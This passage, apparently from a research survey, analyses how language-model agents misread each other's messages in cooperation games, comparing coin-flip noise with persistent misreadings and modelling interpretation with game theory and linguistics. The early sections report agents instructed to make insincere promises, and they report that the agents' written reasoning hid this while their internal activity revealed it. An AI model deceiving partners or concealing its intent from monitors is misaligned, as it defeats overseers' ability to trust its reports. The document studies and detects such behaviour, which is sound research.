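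o3-mini's output fell from 50 to 17 percent of the maximum when requests were automated, even though automation should have made the work easier. In that condition, o3 submitted only 43 percent of the tasks for which it already held every piece, so a refusal to share can't explain all of o3's shortfall.

### Telling a misreading from a choice

An analyst can test whether misreading or incentives led an agent to contribute less by changing one thing at a time. Suppose an agent cuts its contribution to the pool to 6 hours after its partner writes, "I'll hold back this round." The analyst can rerun the conversation from that message, replacing it with a clearer one, such as "I'll contribute 10 hours and draw only 6." If the agent usually contributes 10 hours after the clear message and 6 after the original, misreading explains the cut. If it contributes 6 either way, the analyst can keep the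 clear message and make contributing more profitable, to see whether the agent was responding to its incentives. Each version needs many runs, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

The analyst can also ask the reader, before it acts, what its partner has promised to contribute and what it expects its partner to contribute. When the partner has promised 10 hours and the reader pays only 6, the answers point to different causes:

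| What the reader thinks its partner promised | What it expects its partner to pay | Likely reason for the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 6 hours | misreading |
| 10 hours | 6 hours | distrust |
| 10 hours | 10 hours | deliberate defection |

Payne's models had to make a similar forecast before every action. The questions may make an agent more careful, so the analyst should also run games without them.

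Some apparent defections come from the simulation software rather than from an agent's choice or a partner's misreading. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma simulation in which the software gives an agent a second try if it cannot parse the first answer, and records a defection if it cannot parse the second. The partner would then see a defection that the agent may not have chosen, and the error would be visible only in the raw output.

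An agent's stated reasons are unreliable evidence of why it acted. Yadav and colleagues used a response format that put the actions before the private thoughts, so a thought could justify a decision the agent had already made. Their search also counted every use of the word "leverage", even when an agent only meant to leverage a colleague's data. And o3-mini did about as badly as o3 when software made the requests, though only 0.1 percent of its thoughts contained the phrases the search looked for. Either o3-mini wasn't withholding deliberately or its thoughts didn't show that it was.

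An agent's account of its partner can also mislead. On a scale where 1 is the level for texts that state a motive outright, Gemma 4 12B's rating of the whistleblowing doctor's concern for others was 0.79 when he reported the fraud inside the clinic, but the probe's reading was only 0.05. An agent that writes kindly about its partner may therefore trust that partner less than it appears to.

An agent's internal activity can reveal information that its written reasoning leaves out. Tirapongprasert and colleagues told some agents to deceive their partners and examined rounds in which these agents promised to cooperate. A classifier that used the agents' private reasoning did no better than chance at telling whether they meant to keep the promise, while one that used their internal activity separated the two cases perfectly. But the agents meant to keep only 25 of the 1,261 promises, so the test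 included few sincere ones. The researchers also measured this activity just as the model declared its move, so the measurement shows what the agent was about to do but not why.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) gives more direct evidence of why a model defects. After each sentence of a model's reasoning, the researchers use its internal activity to estimate how strongly it believes that its opponent always cooperates, and how likely it is to defect. A model that leans toward defection just as this belief weakens is probably responding to a changed judgement of its opponent, while one that does so with the belief intact is probably exploiting an opponent it expects to cooperate. The opponents in the study followed fixed strategies, but with a partner that writes messages, the same method could show whether the belief changes at the sentence in which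 the agent interprets an ambiguous phrase.

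## Whether coin-flip noise can describe misreadings

Most game theory on mistakes uses coin-flip noise, in which a move, or a player's perception of it, flips with a fixed probability regardless of circumstances. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) uses a typical version, in which each onlooker independently mistakes cooperation for defection, or defection for cooperation, with probability ε.

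There is a simple argument that coin-flip noise can't describe misreadings. Coin-flip errors strike each round independently, but a reader that misunderstands "hold back" once will probably misunderstand it again. They also don't depend on a message's content or the reader's trust, whereas a suspicious reader may find hostility in an ambiguous phrase. A coin-flip error swaps one move for another, but a reader can come away with a meaning that isn't a move at all. Finally, coin-flip noise has a single known error rate that the sender can't affect, but an agent may understand some partners better than others, and clearer wording prevents many errors.

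There is something to be said against each of these points, and some of the assumptions matter much more than others.

### Misreadings that repeat

The effect of repetition is easy to calculate by comparing two populations of agents. In both, agents honestly report their moves to each other and have only these messages to go on, because payoffs arrive only when the game is over. The only possible error is to read a report of cooperation as a report of defection. In the first population, misreadings are scattered, and every report of cooperation has a 5 percent chance of being misread. In the second, misreadings are persistent, with 5 percent of readers misreading every such report and the rest never doing so.

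Take the scattered case first, with players that use generous tit for tat and forgive a perceived defection with probability g = 1/3. Let e be the error rate and c the long-run probability that a player cooperates. A player perceives cooperation when its partner cooperates and it reads the message correctly, which has probability c(1 − e), and it then cooperates. Otherwise it cooperates only if it forgives. So in the long run:

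c = c(1 − e) + g[1 − c(1 − e)]

Solving for c gives:

c = g / [1 − (1 − g)(1 − e)] = 0.333 / 0.367 = 0.91

Plain tit for tat never forgives, so g is 0 and the only solution is c = 0. Each misreading turns a chain of cooperation into a chain of defection, and no error turns it back. The probability of cooperating after n messages is 0.95ⁿ, which is 60 percent after 10 messages and 8 percent after 50.

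In the persistent case, the outcome depends on how many of the two players are misreaders. Neither player is a misreader in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent of pairs, and these pairs always cooperate. Exactly one player is a misreader in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5 percent of pairs. The misreader reads every move as defection, so under generous tit for tat it cooperates only when it forgives, which is a third of the time. Its partner reads correctly, so it cooperates whenever the misreader just cooperated and forgives a third of the misreader's defections, for a rate of 1/3 + 2/9 = 5/9. The pair's average cooperation rate is 4/9, or about 0.44. In the remaining 0.25 percent of pairs, both players are misreaders and each cooperates a third of the time.

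| | Share of pairs | Cooperation, generous tit for tat | Cooperation, tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player misreads | 90.25% | 1 | 1 |
| One player misreads | 9.5% | 0.44 | 0 |
| Both players misread | 0.25% | 0.33 | 0 |
| **Average, persistent misreadings** | 100% | **0.95** | **0.90** |
| **Average, scattered misreadings** | 100% | **0.91** | **0** |

Persistence raises average cooperation under both strategies because a misreading does the most harm to a pair that is cooperating. A pair already in conflict has less cooperation left to misread, so concentrating the misreadings in a few pairs protects cooperation in the others.

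But about one pair in ten is now stuck in a conflict that forgiveness doesn't end. When misreadings are scattered, forgiving once can restore cooperation until the next error. Even after forgiving, a persistent misreader takes its partner's next friendly message for another defection, so it would have to forgive in every round. If players forgave two thirds of perceived defections instead of one third, cooperation would rise to 0.98 with scattered misreadings, but only to 0.78 in a pair with one persistent misreader.

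In such a pair, the agent that misreads messages loses little from its mistakes, while its partner loses much more. With the usual payoffs and a forgiveness rate of one third, the misreader averages 2.70 points a round and its partner 1.59, when each could have had 3.

The figure of 0.90 for tit for tat depends on most readers never making a mistake. If the tendency to misread passed from one reader to another even once in a thousand rounds, every pair would eventually have a misreading, and tit for tat would again end at zero. Generous tit for tat would settle between 0.91 and 0.95.

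Whether misreadings persist depends on the writer as well as the reader. Suppose the reader misunderstands one of the 20 phrases the writer might use to report cooperation. If the writer picks one of the 20 at random each round, each report of cooperation has an independent 5 percent chance of being misread. If the writer always uses the same phrase, the reader misunderstands either every such report or none. So whether misreadings can reasonably be modeled as coin flips depends partly on how much agents vary their wording.

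Independence can also fail between agents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer. This tendency is stronger among accurate models and among those that share a developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar errors. Neither study tested messages between agents, so this is only indirect evidence about misreading.

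If misreading did come from the underlying model, and both agents in a pair ran on the same one, both would misread or neither would. In the example, average cooperation under generous tit for tat would rise again, to 0.97, and only 5 percent of pairs would be in conflict. But a second reader running on the same model would catch no errors, because it would make the same ones. Both readers would misread a message once in 20 times, compared with once in 400 for two independent readers with the same 5 percent error rate.

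### Misreadings that follow suspicion

*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2017) models someone who interprets each ambiguous signal to fit what they already think more likely, and then remembers only the interpretation. The paper's worked example is abstract, but it applies easily to a reader deciding whether its partner is friendly.

Suppose that a clear message reflects the partner's real attitude two times in three, so that a friendly one doubles the odds that the partner is friendly and a hostile one halves them. Over 12 rounds, two readers get the same three clearly friendly messages, two clearly hostile ones and five ambiguous ones, and in two rounds they get nothing. One reader starts out 75 percent confident that the partner is friendly, the other 25 percent:

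| Message | Trusting reader | Suspicious reader |
|---|---|---|
| Before any message | 75% | 25% |
| Round 1: friendly | 86% | 40% |
| Round 2: ambiguous | 92% | 25% |
| Round 3: none | 92% | 25% |
| Round 4: ambiguous | 96% | 14% |
| Round 5: hostile | 92% | 8% |
| After all 12 rounds | 99.5% | 2% |
| After all 12 rounds, ignoring ambiguous messages | 86% | 40% |

Each reader becomes nearly certain of what it already believed, even though the clear messages slightly favour trust and would have made both readers more trusting if they had ignored the ambiguous ones. Coin-flip noise has no mechanism for this, since it gives both readers the same chance of misreading a message whatever they believe.

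People interpret evidence this way to some extent. Fryer and colleagues had more than 600 people read summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty and judge which side each one supported. Judgements differed by 0.8 standard deviations between readers at opposite extremes of prior opinion. This result does not show whether language models read their partners' messages the same way.

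Misreadings can be modeled mathematically even if they depend on what the reader already believes. According to Fryer and colleagues, Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag published a model in 1999 in which people have a fixed probability of misinterpreting a signal that contradicts their current belief.

A more serious objection is that trust may affect the reader only after it has read the message. A reader with a constant 5 percent error rate will still retaliate more against a partner it distrusts because, by Bayes' rule, a message it reads as hostile is less likely to be a misreading when it comes from that partner. So more frequent retaliation by distrustful agents doesn't show that they misread more often.

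The effect in the model also depends on forgetting the original words, so it is more likely in agents that rely on notes than in agents that keep the whole transcript.

### Meanings that are not moves

In the computing pool, a reader might take "I'll hold back this round" as the start of a bargain when the writer was only offering to draw less. Coin-flip noise cannot represent this error, because it can change a cooperative message only into a hostile one.

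An error matrix does have a place for it. Each row is something the writer might mean, each column something the reader might understand, and each cell the probability of that combination. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

| Writer means | Reader understands: "I'll draw less" | Reader understands: "I'll pay less" | Reader understands: "Make me an offer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll draw less" | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
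| "I'll pay less" | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| "Make me an offer" | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Suppose the reader contributes in full if it expects a smaller draw, a third of the time if it expects a smaller payment, and half the time if it interprets the message as a request for an offer. After a genuine offer to draw less, it contributes in full with probability 0.90 + 0.04/3 + 0.06/2 = 0.94. To predict the next move, we can therefore replace the whole first row with a 6 percent chance that a friendly message goes unrewarded. This is a good defence of the simple model when the reader has only two moves, however it interprets the message. The defence is weaker over several rounds, because a reader that thinks it is bargaining will wait for a counteroffer and may react badly if none comes.

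Models with unequal errors and additional moves already exist. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, study populations in which people decide whether to help others according to their reputations. Under one rule, Stern Judging, people earn a good reputation by helping someone in good standing or refusing someone in bad standing, and a bad reputation otherwise. The rule holds up against people who act differently if the benefit of help, b, is large enough relative to its cost, c:

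b/c > 1 / [(1 − ε)(1 − μₑ)(1 − 2μ)]

Here ε is the probability that observers mistake a refusal for help, μₑ the probability that someone who means to help fails to, and μ the probability that a person gets the opposite of the reputation they earned. If all three are 5 percent, the benefit has to exceed the cost by at least 23 percent. Errors in assigning reputations count double because they can turn a good reputation bad or a bad one good. Glynatsi and colleagues also add costly punishment as a third action and note that more actions are easy to include. Their model covers public reputations, not pairs of agents in a repeated game, but it shows that exact results are possible with unequal error rates and extra actions.

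A matrix of error rates can only be filled in after someone lists the possible meanings. Ten meanings require 90 separate error rates, and readers can come up with meanings that nobody listed. In the bargaining games of Yao and colleagues, an agent mistook its partner's description of the partner's own projects for a claim about the rules they shared. A catch-all column for "something else" would record this error, but it wouldn't predict what an agent does when it is mistaken about the rules.

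### Error rates that vary or that nobody knows

An agent might understand one partner nearly perfectly and misread another often. If the agents are forgiving, this variation can have little effect on average cooperation. Suppose that half of all pairs never misread a message and the other half misread 10 percent of messages at random. By the formula for generous tit for tat, the first half always cooperate and the second half cooperate 83 percent of the time, for an average of 92 percent. If every pair misread 5 percent of messages, the average would be 91 percent. Variation makes a larger difference when some error rates are very high. Persistent misreading is the extreme case, since each reader's error rate is either 0 or 100 percent.

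Even in experiments that use coin-flip noise, the agents may not know its rate. Tirapongprasert and colleagues reversed 10 percent of moves but told their language-model agents only that a player "can occasionally end up taking an unintended action", so the agents had to guess the rate.

Game theorists have studied players who don't know how reliable their information is. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2010), in *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown*, analyse games in which players don't know how the signals they see relate to the moves behind them, though everyone sees the same signals. Yamamoto (2012), in *Individual Learning and Cooperation in Noisy Repeated Games*, comes closer to the case of two agents reading each other's messages, because each player learns privately how signals relate to moves and can't observe what the other has learned. Yamamoto proves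 that in some equilibria both players eventually do as well as if they had known the facts from the start.

The proof therefore shows that suitable strategies exist even when the error rate is unknown. But it doesn't show that language-model agents would find them, or that two agents would work together long enough to benefit.

### The writer's part

If clearer wording makes a misreading less likely, the error rate is partly the writer's choice. Dewatripont and Tirole (2004), in *Modes of Communication*, build this into a model in which the probability that the reader takes in the message is the product of two efforts:

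p = xy

Here x is the sender's effort to be clear and y is the reader's effort to understand, each between 0 and 1. If both are 0.9, the message gets through 81 percent of the time. If the sender's effort drops to 0.5 while the reader's stays at 0.9, the success rate falls to 45 percent.

Because the efforts multiply, each side gains more from trying when the other tries too, and there is always an equilibrium in which the sender doesn't bother to explain and the reader doesn't bother to read. When their interests are far apart, both sides put in less effort, and if even starting to communicate takes effort, communication can collapse suddenly. A quarrel might therefore lead to careless messages and careless reading, which would cause more misunderstandings and prolong the quarrel.

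Close agreement is also a danger, because in the model it can lead the sender to stop explaining its recommendations. If the reader trusts the sender enough to follow a recommendation without understanding the reasons, the sender gains nothing by explaining them.

The model doesn't quite describe misreading, because a failure in it leaves the reader with no information rather than a wrong meaning. It also assumes that people prefer to avoid effort. A language-model agent may use more computing time to write a careful message, but it is unclear whether that would lead it to take less care. Whether or not it would, an error rate measured with one style of writing may be badly wrong for another, as Yang and colleagues showed with their reworded questions.

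The coin-flip model can still account for the writer's influence if the writing never changes. When every agent fills in the same template, the template's clarity helps determine e. The model fails when writers adapt, for example by explaining more after a misunderstanding.

### What the argument defeats

A better mathematical model could address nearly all of these criticisms. Error matrices allow for many meanings and unequal errors, and the rates in them can depend on the reader's trust or the writer's wording. Errors can also be correlated across rounds or between agents. A model can include a hidden state, a fact that affects play but that the players can't observe, such as whether a reader misunderstands a phrase its partner often uses. The models of hidden intentions discussed earlier work in much the same way.

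The comparison of scattered and persistent misreadings shows that treating misreadings as independent coin flips can be badly wrong. But the comparison itself uses a mathematical model, in which a hidden state determines whether each reader always misreads or never does. It is therefore a sound argument against independent coin flips with a single known rate, but it gives no reason to abandon mathematical models of misreading.

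However, richer models need more data. If the 90 error rates for ten meanings differ across three levels of trust, there are 270 to estimate, and if they also differ across five partners, there are 1,350. No published study of language-model agents has nearly enough data to estimate that many. A model with that many parameters could also fit almost any record of play, so a good fit would be weak evidence that the model is right.

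Simple models can sometimes reproduce the behavior of language-model agents. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (2026) describes agents whose mutual cooperation first fell and then rose as messages took longer to arrive. The researchers suggest that delay postpones retaliation, which tempts agents to defect, but that long delays also make chains of retaliation less likely. A simple program that chose its moves at random, with probabilities set by a few parameters, reproduced the pattern when the researchers set those parameters within a suitable range. This is encouraging for simple models, but the study examined delayed messages rather than misread ones.

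An error matrix also takes the probabilities as given. It can show how often readers take "hold back" for a refusal to pay, but not why they do, or how they will read a phrase that isn't in the table. Explaining or predicting those readings requires a model of how writers and readers come to share a language or fail to.

### Words, numbers and injected noise

In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that might seem to test whether language behaves like noise. Pairs of agents running on GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 played 26,880 games. They played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games, either once or for ten rounds, and each agent had instructions to be cooperative or selfish.

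Before each decision, some pairs of agents exchanged messages in English, some exchanged ten numbers each, and some had no messages. In one version of the number condition, the agents were told to use the numbers as messages. In another, they were told only to produce random numbers. In a third, software generated random numbers and showed them to both agents as if the agents had sent them.

The effect of natural language varied greatly between models. In the final round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of one cooperative and one selfish GPT-4o agent cooperated 53 percent of the time with English messages and 19 percent with numbers. Pairs of selfish DeepSeek-V3 agents cooperated 18 percent of the time with English and 96 percent with numbers.

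The researchers also tested whether an agent's choice in one-shot games was linked to the most frequent number in its partner's message. They found a link in 21 of 60 combinations of model, game and personalities when the agents had written the numbers as messages, but in none of 53 when software had injected them. Chance alone would produce about three links in each group.

Yet injected numbers could change behaviour. In one-shot prisoner's dilemma games, two cooperative Mistral Large agents cooperated 59 percent of the time with injected numbers and 95 percent of the time without them. The presence of the numbers reduced cooperation, though their particular values seem not to have mattered. Coin-flip noise, by contrast, does damage only in the rounds where it reverses a move or a perception.

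An earlier version of the study, which tested only GPT-4o, compared how cooperation rose and fell from round to round. Buscemi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.35 between games with English messages and games with injected decimal numbers, and a higher correlation of 0.44 between games with English messages and games with no messages. Much of the similarity between the first two therefore probably comes from the games themselves, rather than from language and noise having similar effects.

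None of this shows how well coin-flip noise describes misreadings, because the researchers never recorded what a reader took a message to mean. Injected numbers don't imitate misreadings either, because they have no meaning to get wrong, and in the repeated games the agents could see each other's true past moves. The numbers that agents wrote as messages also often had no correct interpretation. In 18 one-shot games of Stag Hunt, in which cooperating is the best choice only if the partner cooperates too, a cooperative GPT-4o agent sent a row of 4s and its selfish partner replied with a row of 3s. The cooperative agent then cooperated in nine games and defected in nine.

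The instructions also told only the agents that wrote in English to "be convincing", so some of the difference between words and numbers may come from the attempt to persuade. The repeated prisoner's dilemma was unusual too, because the agents knew it would last ten rounds and the prompt said that only the penalty from the last round would count. Retaliating in the first nine rounds therefore did not add to an agent's final penalty, which makes the game a poor guide to how agents respond to a perceived betrayal when every round matters.

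### When the simple model will do

Scattered and persistent misreadings cannot be told apart in a single message, since both give a 5 percent chance of error. The difference grows as the same two agents exchange more messages. Coin-flip noise is therefore a fair approximation for agents that change partners often, or that vary their wording so much that a misunderstood phrase rarely recurs.

Coin-flip noise can also be good enough for long partnerships if the agents are forgiving and only average cooperation matters. In the example, it comes close to the true average with generous tit for tat but not with plain tit for tat. With either strategy, it misses the pairs stuck in conflict, so an operator who wants to know how many partnerships will break down needs a model that allows for persistent misreadings.

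The simple model also suits messages that explicitly name one of two moves, such as "I will contribute 10 hours", because they have few other possible meanings. It is exactly right when software reverses moves at random, as in the experiments of Tirapongprasert and colleagues, but that is not evidence about the errors agents make on their own.

An experimenter could test whether language-model agents' misreadings are independent or persistent by sending each of 1,000 readers the same friendly phrase in two rounds and asking each time what it means. If 5 percent of answers are wrong, two or three readers should misread the phrase both times if the errors are independent, and 50 should if they are fully persistent. Repeating the test with a different friendly phrase in the second round would show whether the errors come from the phrase or the reader.

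## Models that represent meaning

Models from economics and linguistics can help explain why a reader interprets "I'll hold back this round" as a refusal to pay. They describe what each side knows about the other's words, or how a reader gets from words to a meaning. Most of them cover only how a reader interprets a single message.

### Not knowing which words a partner has

*Language Barriers* (Blume and Board, 2009) treats competence in a language as private information. A sender's competence is the set of messages it can use, and a receiver's is how finely it can tell messages apart. Each player knows its own competence but only the probability distribution of the other's. The channel is perfect, and in the main analysis both players want the same outcome, so neither channel noise nor deception can cause communication to fail.

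Their simplest example translates easily to the computing pool. One agent needs between 0 and 10 hours, with every amount equally likely, and its partner has to reserve hours for it. Both lose the square of the difference between the hours needed and the hours reserved. The agent can always stay silent. Half the time, its software also lets it send a "heavy load" flag.

In equilibrium, an agent that has the flag sends it when the agent needs more than 6.2 hours. The partner reserves 8.1 hours if it sees the flag and 4.3 if it doesn't. It would reserve 3.1 hours if it knew that the agent had the flag and chose not to send it, and 5 if it knew that the agent had no flag. It reserves 4.3 because it can't tell these cases apart, so silence mixes information about the agent's needs with information about its vocabulary. The published version of *Language Barriers* (2013) calls this mixture "indeterminacy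 of meaning". Blume and Board prove that when players have the same interests and the sender might have any vocabulary, even the best equilibrium has this indeterminacy.

The published version also reports that communication can suffer badly even when both players are competent enough and this is common knowledge. Suppose an agent has one of two plans to convey, and there are three code words, A, B and C, with no set meaning. Everybody knows that each agent has exactly two of the words. Two words are enough for two plans, but the partner doesn't know which two the agent has, so it needs one fixed response to each word. With three words and two responses, at least two words get the same response, and an agent that has only those two can't convey its plan. If every pair of words is equally likely, this happens a third of the time, and the partner then guesses right half the time. They therefore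 fail in one case in six, but would never fail if the partner knew which words the agent had. *Failure of common knowledge of language in common-interest communication games* (Blume, 2018) shows that full efficiency is possible again when the sender has enough spare messages.

A player can also be unsure what the other player knows about its vocabulary. In *Higher-Order Uncertainty About Language*, Blume and Board (2013) imagine a customer who wants a bow saw, doesn't know the name and asks for a hacksaw. The clerk can't tell whether she wants a hacksaw, and a customer who does want one can't tell whether the clerk will take her request literally. Doubts like the second customer's barely lower the average payoff when both sides want the same thing. When their interests partly conflict, these doubts can end communication altogether, so they are a more serious problem for agents sharing a pool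 than for agents working on a common task.

Uncertainty about vocabulary can also help players whose interests conflict. If a sender may have had no other message available, the receiver reacts less strongly to a modest claim, and the sender has less reason to exaggerate. Blume and Board show that, in the standard model of biased advice, the right amount of this uncertainty works as well as the best neutral mediator.

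Their players still never misread a message in the sense used here. In equilibrium each player knows the other's strategy, so the receiver always draws the best conclusion the message allows. The partner that reserves 4.3 hours will usually reserve the wrong amount of time, but it hasn't misunderstood the message. The messages also have no fixed meaning in the model, so "heavy load" could mean a light one.

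### Messages a player does not understand

*Partial Language Competence* (Hagenbach and Koessler, 2019) comes closer to real misunderstanding. Its players can send and receive every message but understand only some. A player knows what the other messages lead to on average, but not what each one does. In the paper's example, a French tourist in China points at a menu he can't read. Three quarters of the dishes the restaurant serves are rice and one quarter are noodles, so he expects rice with probability three quarters whatever he points at.

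A reader in the pool might likewise understand neither "hold back", which its partner uses to mean drawing less, nor "sit out", which means paying nothing. If three quarters of such messages are "hold back", the reader gives each one a 75 percent chance of being friendly. That estimate is right on average but far too high whenever the message is "sit out".

Hagenbach and Koessler also show that players can fail because neither knows what the other understands. A sender has one of two equally likely facts to convey and three messages to choose from. The receiver understands exactly one of the messages, which is equally likely to be any of the three. The receiver gets 1 for acting on the right fact, loses 3 for acting on the wrong one and gets 0 for playing safe, so it acts only if it is at least 75 percent sure.

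Suppose the sender uses message 1 for the first fact and message 2 for the second. A receiver that understands either message can tell the facts apart, by elimination if necessary. A receiver that understands only message 3 can't, so it plays safe. The sender could instead split the second fact between two messages, sending message 2 with probability α and message 3 otherwise. When a receiver that understands only message 2 gets a message it doesn't understand, it is sure enough of the first fact only if 1/(2 − α) ≥ 3/4, so α must be at least 2/3. For a receiver that understands only message 3, the condition is 1/(1 + α) ≥ 3/4, so α can be at most 1/3. No value of α satisfies both conditions. If the sender knew which message the receiver understood, it could always get the fact across.

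These players know which messages they don't understand, but the reader in the pool thinks it understands "hold back", so it has no reason to fall back on an average.

*Meaning in Communication Games* (Blume, 2021) allows for agents who misread a message confidently. Messages have conventional meanings, but a random "translation" may turn the message sent into a different one. The sender starts from the conventional meanings, works out the best reply to them, then the best reply to that, and so on until the reply stops changing.

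In one of Blume's games, a sender wants to express either skepticism about a scientific claim or support for it. The receiver gets 10 points for responding to the right view, 0 for responding to the wrong one and 9 for ignoring the sender. The sender gets 10 if the receiver understands, 9 if it misunderstands and 0 if it ignores the sender. With probability p, whatever the sender says comes across as support.

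When the receiver reads a message of support, the probability that it is genuine is 1/(1 + p). Responding earns 10/(1 + p) points on average, which is less than the 9 points from ignoring the message if p exceeds 1/9. The receiver then ignores messages of support, so supporters pretend to be skeptics because they would rather be misunderstood than ignored. Skeptical messages then carry no information either, and the receiver ignores all messages. A misreading rate of just over 11 percent therefore ends communication, although both players would prefer that the receiver understood. The threshold is this low because the receiver earns almost as much by ignoring messages as by responding correctly. The error rate is an assumption of the model, as it is in coin-flip noise.

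### What the writer probably meant

Linguists have tried to explain where such errors come from. In the noisy-channel model, a reader treats words as imperfect evidence of what the writer meant. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, write it as:

P(m | u) ∝ P(u | m) × P(m)

Here u is the utterance and m is something the writer may have meant. P(m) is the probability, before reading u, that the writer meant m, and P(u | m) is the probability that a writer who meant m would produce u. For example, people often take "the mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle, because leaving out "to" is a common slip and the literal meaning, that the candle received the daughter, is unlikely.

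At least one language model has behaved in the same way. According to *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), ChatGPT gave a non-literal interpretation to 74 percent of such implausible sentences, and to 92 percent of those in which a missing "to" would explain the implausibility.

The formula also works for phrases that are ambiguous but have no missing words, such as "I'll hold back this round". Suppose that writers who mean to draw less would use this phrase 30 percent of the time, and writers who mean to pay less would use it 20 percent of the time. The phrase is then 1.5 times as likely to come from a writer with the friendly meaning, drawing less. A reader that already thought its partner 80 percent likely to be planning a smaller draw becomes 86 percent sure of it. A reader that started at 25 percent rises only to 33 percent, and concludes that the partner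 will pay less. The two readers have the same words and the same knowledge of English, but a reader whose prior trust is below 40 percent will choose the unfriendly meaning.

A clearer message makes trust matter less, but only if the reader thinks the writer uses words reliably. Wu and Cai call this belief "fidelity". In their illustration, an utterance favours one meaning over another by about 70 to 1 if the listener thinks the speaker is reliable, and by about 4 to 1 if not. Applied to the pool, with "I'll contribute 10 hours and draw only 6" as the clear message, these odds give the following probabilities that the partner means to draw less:

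| Prior trust | "I'll hold back this round" | Clear message, reliable writer | Clear message, unreliable writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 86% | 99.6% | 94% |
| 25% | 33% | 96% | 57% |
| 10% | 14% | 89% | 31% |

Discounting a writer's words can itself cause misreadings. Wu and Cai describe an experiment by Lev-Ari in which listeners clicked on pictures of a witch, a man on a magic carpet and Santa, then heard "click the ferry". The display showed a ferry and a mermaid but no fairy. Listeners clicked on the mermaid more often when the speaker was non-native and had made mistakes earlier, evidently because they relied on the theme of imaginary creatures instead of the word.

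In the attribution formula for perceived defections, the reader applied its trust after settling on a meaning. Here trust helps determine the meaning, so a reader must avoid counting it twice. With the numbers above, "hold back" should raise a suspicious reader's trust from 25 to 33 percent. But if the reader writes "partner will pay less" in its notes and later treats the note as a fact, its trust will fall. The beliefs of the two readers in the model by Fryer and colleagues diverged in much this way.

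P(u | m) is the hard part to measure. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025) applies the model to sentences such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sound fine until one tries to work out what they mean. The researchers could take the probability of each sentence from a language model, but they had to use plausible corrections, and the number of edits each one needed, to estimate the probability that someone who intended one sentence would produce another. P(u | m) is also hard to measure for an ambiguous phrase, where counting edits doesn't help because no word is wrong.

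### Why the writer chose these words

The rational speech act model derives P(u | m) from the choices open to the writer. It begins with an imaginary literal reader, L₀, which considers every meaning the words allow. The writer, S, prefers words that would lead this reader to the right meaning and that cost little to produce. The actual reader, L, then works backwards from the writer's choice. In simplified form:

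L₀(m | u) ∝ 1 if u can mean m, and 0 otherwise

S(u | m) ∝ exp{α[log L₀(m | u) − c(u)]}

L(m | u) ∝ S(u | m) × P(m)

The cost of an utterance is c(u), and α is how consistently the writer picks the best one. Suppose that α is 1, c(u) is 0 for every utterance, and the writer has two phrases: "I'll hold back", which can mean drawing less or paying less, and "I'll pay less", which can only mean paying less. A writer that plans to draw less has to say "I'll hold back". If it plans to pay less, the clear phrase is twice as informative, so it says "I'll hold back" only a third of the time. "I'll hold back" therefore favours the friendly meaning, drawing less, by 3 to 1. The reader is in effect reasoning that a partner planning to pay less would probably have said so.

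This reasoning assumes that the writer wants the reader to understand. Suppose instead that a writer planning to pay less always says "I'll hold back" to hide its plan, while a friendly writer, which could also say "I'll draw less", uses the vague phrase only a third of the time. The vague phrase then favours the hostile meaning by 3 to 1. A reader that doubts its partner's candour can therefore treat vagueness as a bad sign, even if the two agree on what every phrase can mean.

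### Learning a partner's vocabulary

The basic rational speech act model also assumes that writer and reader agree on what each phrase can mean. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) drops this assumption. In its model, an agent is uncertain what each partner's words mean and uses Bayes' rule to revise its beliefs after every exchange. The agent begins with expectations about people in general, and what it learns from one partner slightly changes what it expects of the next.

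The model accounts for a well-known result. When people repeatedly describe the same odd shapes to a partner, they shorten a phrase like "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" to "martini" within a few rounds. With a new partner, they go back to longer descriptions. In the classic experiment of this kind, listeners misunderstood only about 2.3 percent of the time.

Misunderstandings can persist if both sides learn from the same mistake. Suppose A says "hold back" to mean drawing less and B takes it to mean paying less. When they discover the error, B learns that A means drawing less, and A learns that B understands it as paying less. If each fully adopts the other's meaning, they misunderstand each other again in the next round, like two tit-for-tat players retaliating in turn. Hawkins and colleagues note that this symmetry leads to conflicting beliefs, and that recovery depends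 on several things, including memory. Their model can give less weight to older exchanges. If each round counts for 80 percent as much as the one after it, a misunderstanding ten rounds old has about a tenth of the weight of a new one.

The agents in this model always cooperate, and after each round both learn what the speaker meant and what the listener chose. Agents sharing a pool may have neither advantage.

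### Treating an odd move as an accident

*Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) covers games in which players can exploit each other over many rounds but exchange no messages. Its method, symbolic noise detection, learns a partner's habits and treats an isolated departure from them as a possible accident.

The program keeps four rules describing the partner's behavior, one for each possible outcome of the previous round, such as "after we both cooperate, it cooperates". The rules initially describe tit for tat. Once the partner has behaved the same way several times in the same situation, the program treats that rule as firm. If the partner then breaks the rule, the program still acts as if it holds, but starts counting violations. A move that fits the rule resets the count to zero. If the count exceeds a limit, which was four in the most successful version, the program treats the partner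 as having changed and starts learning its behavior again.

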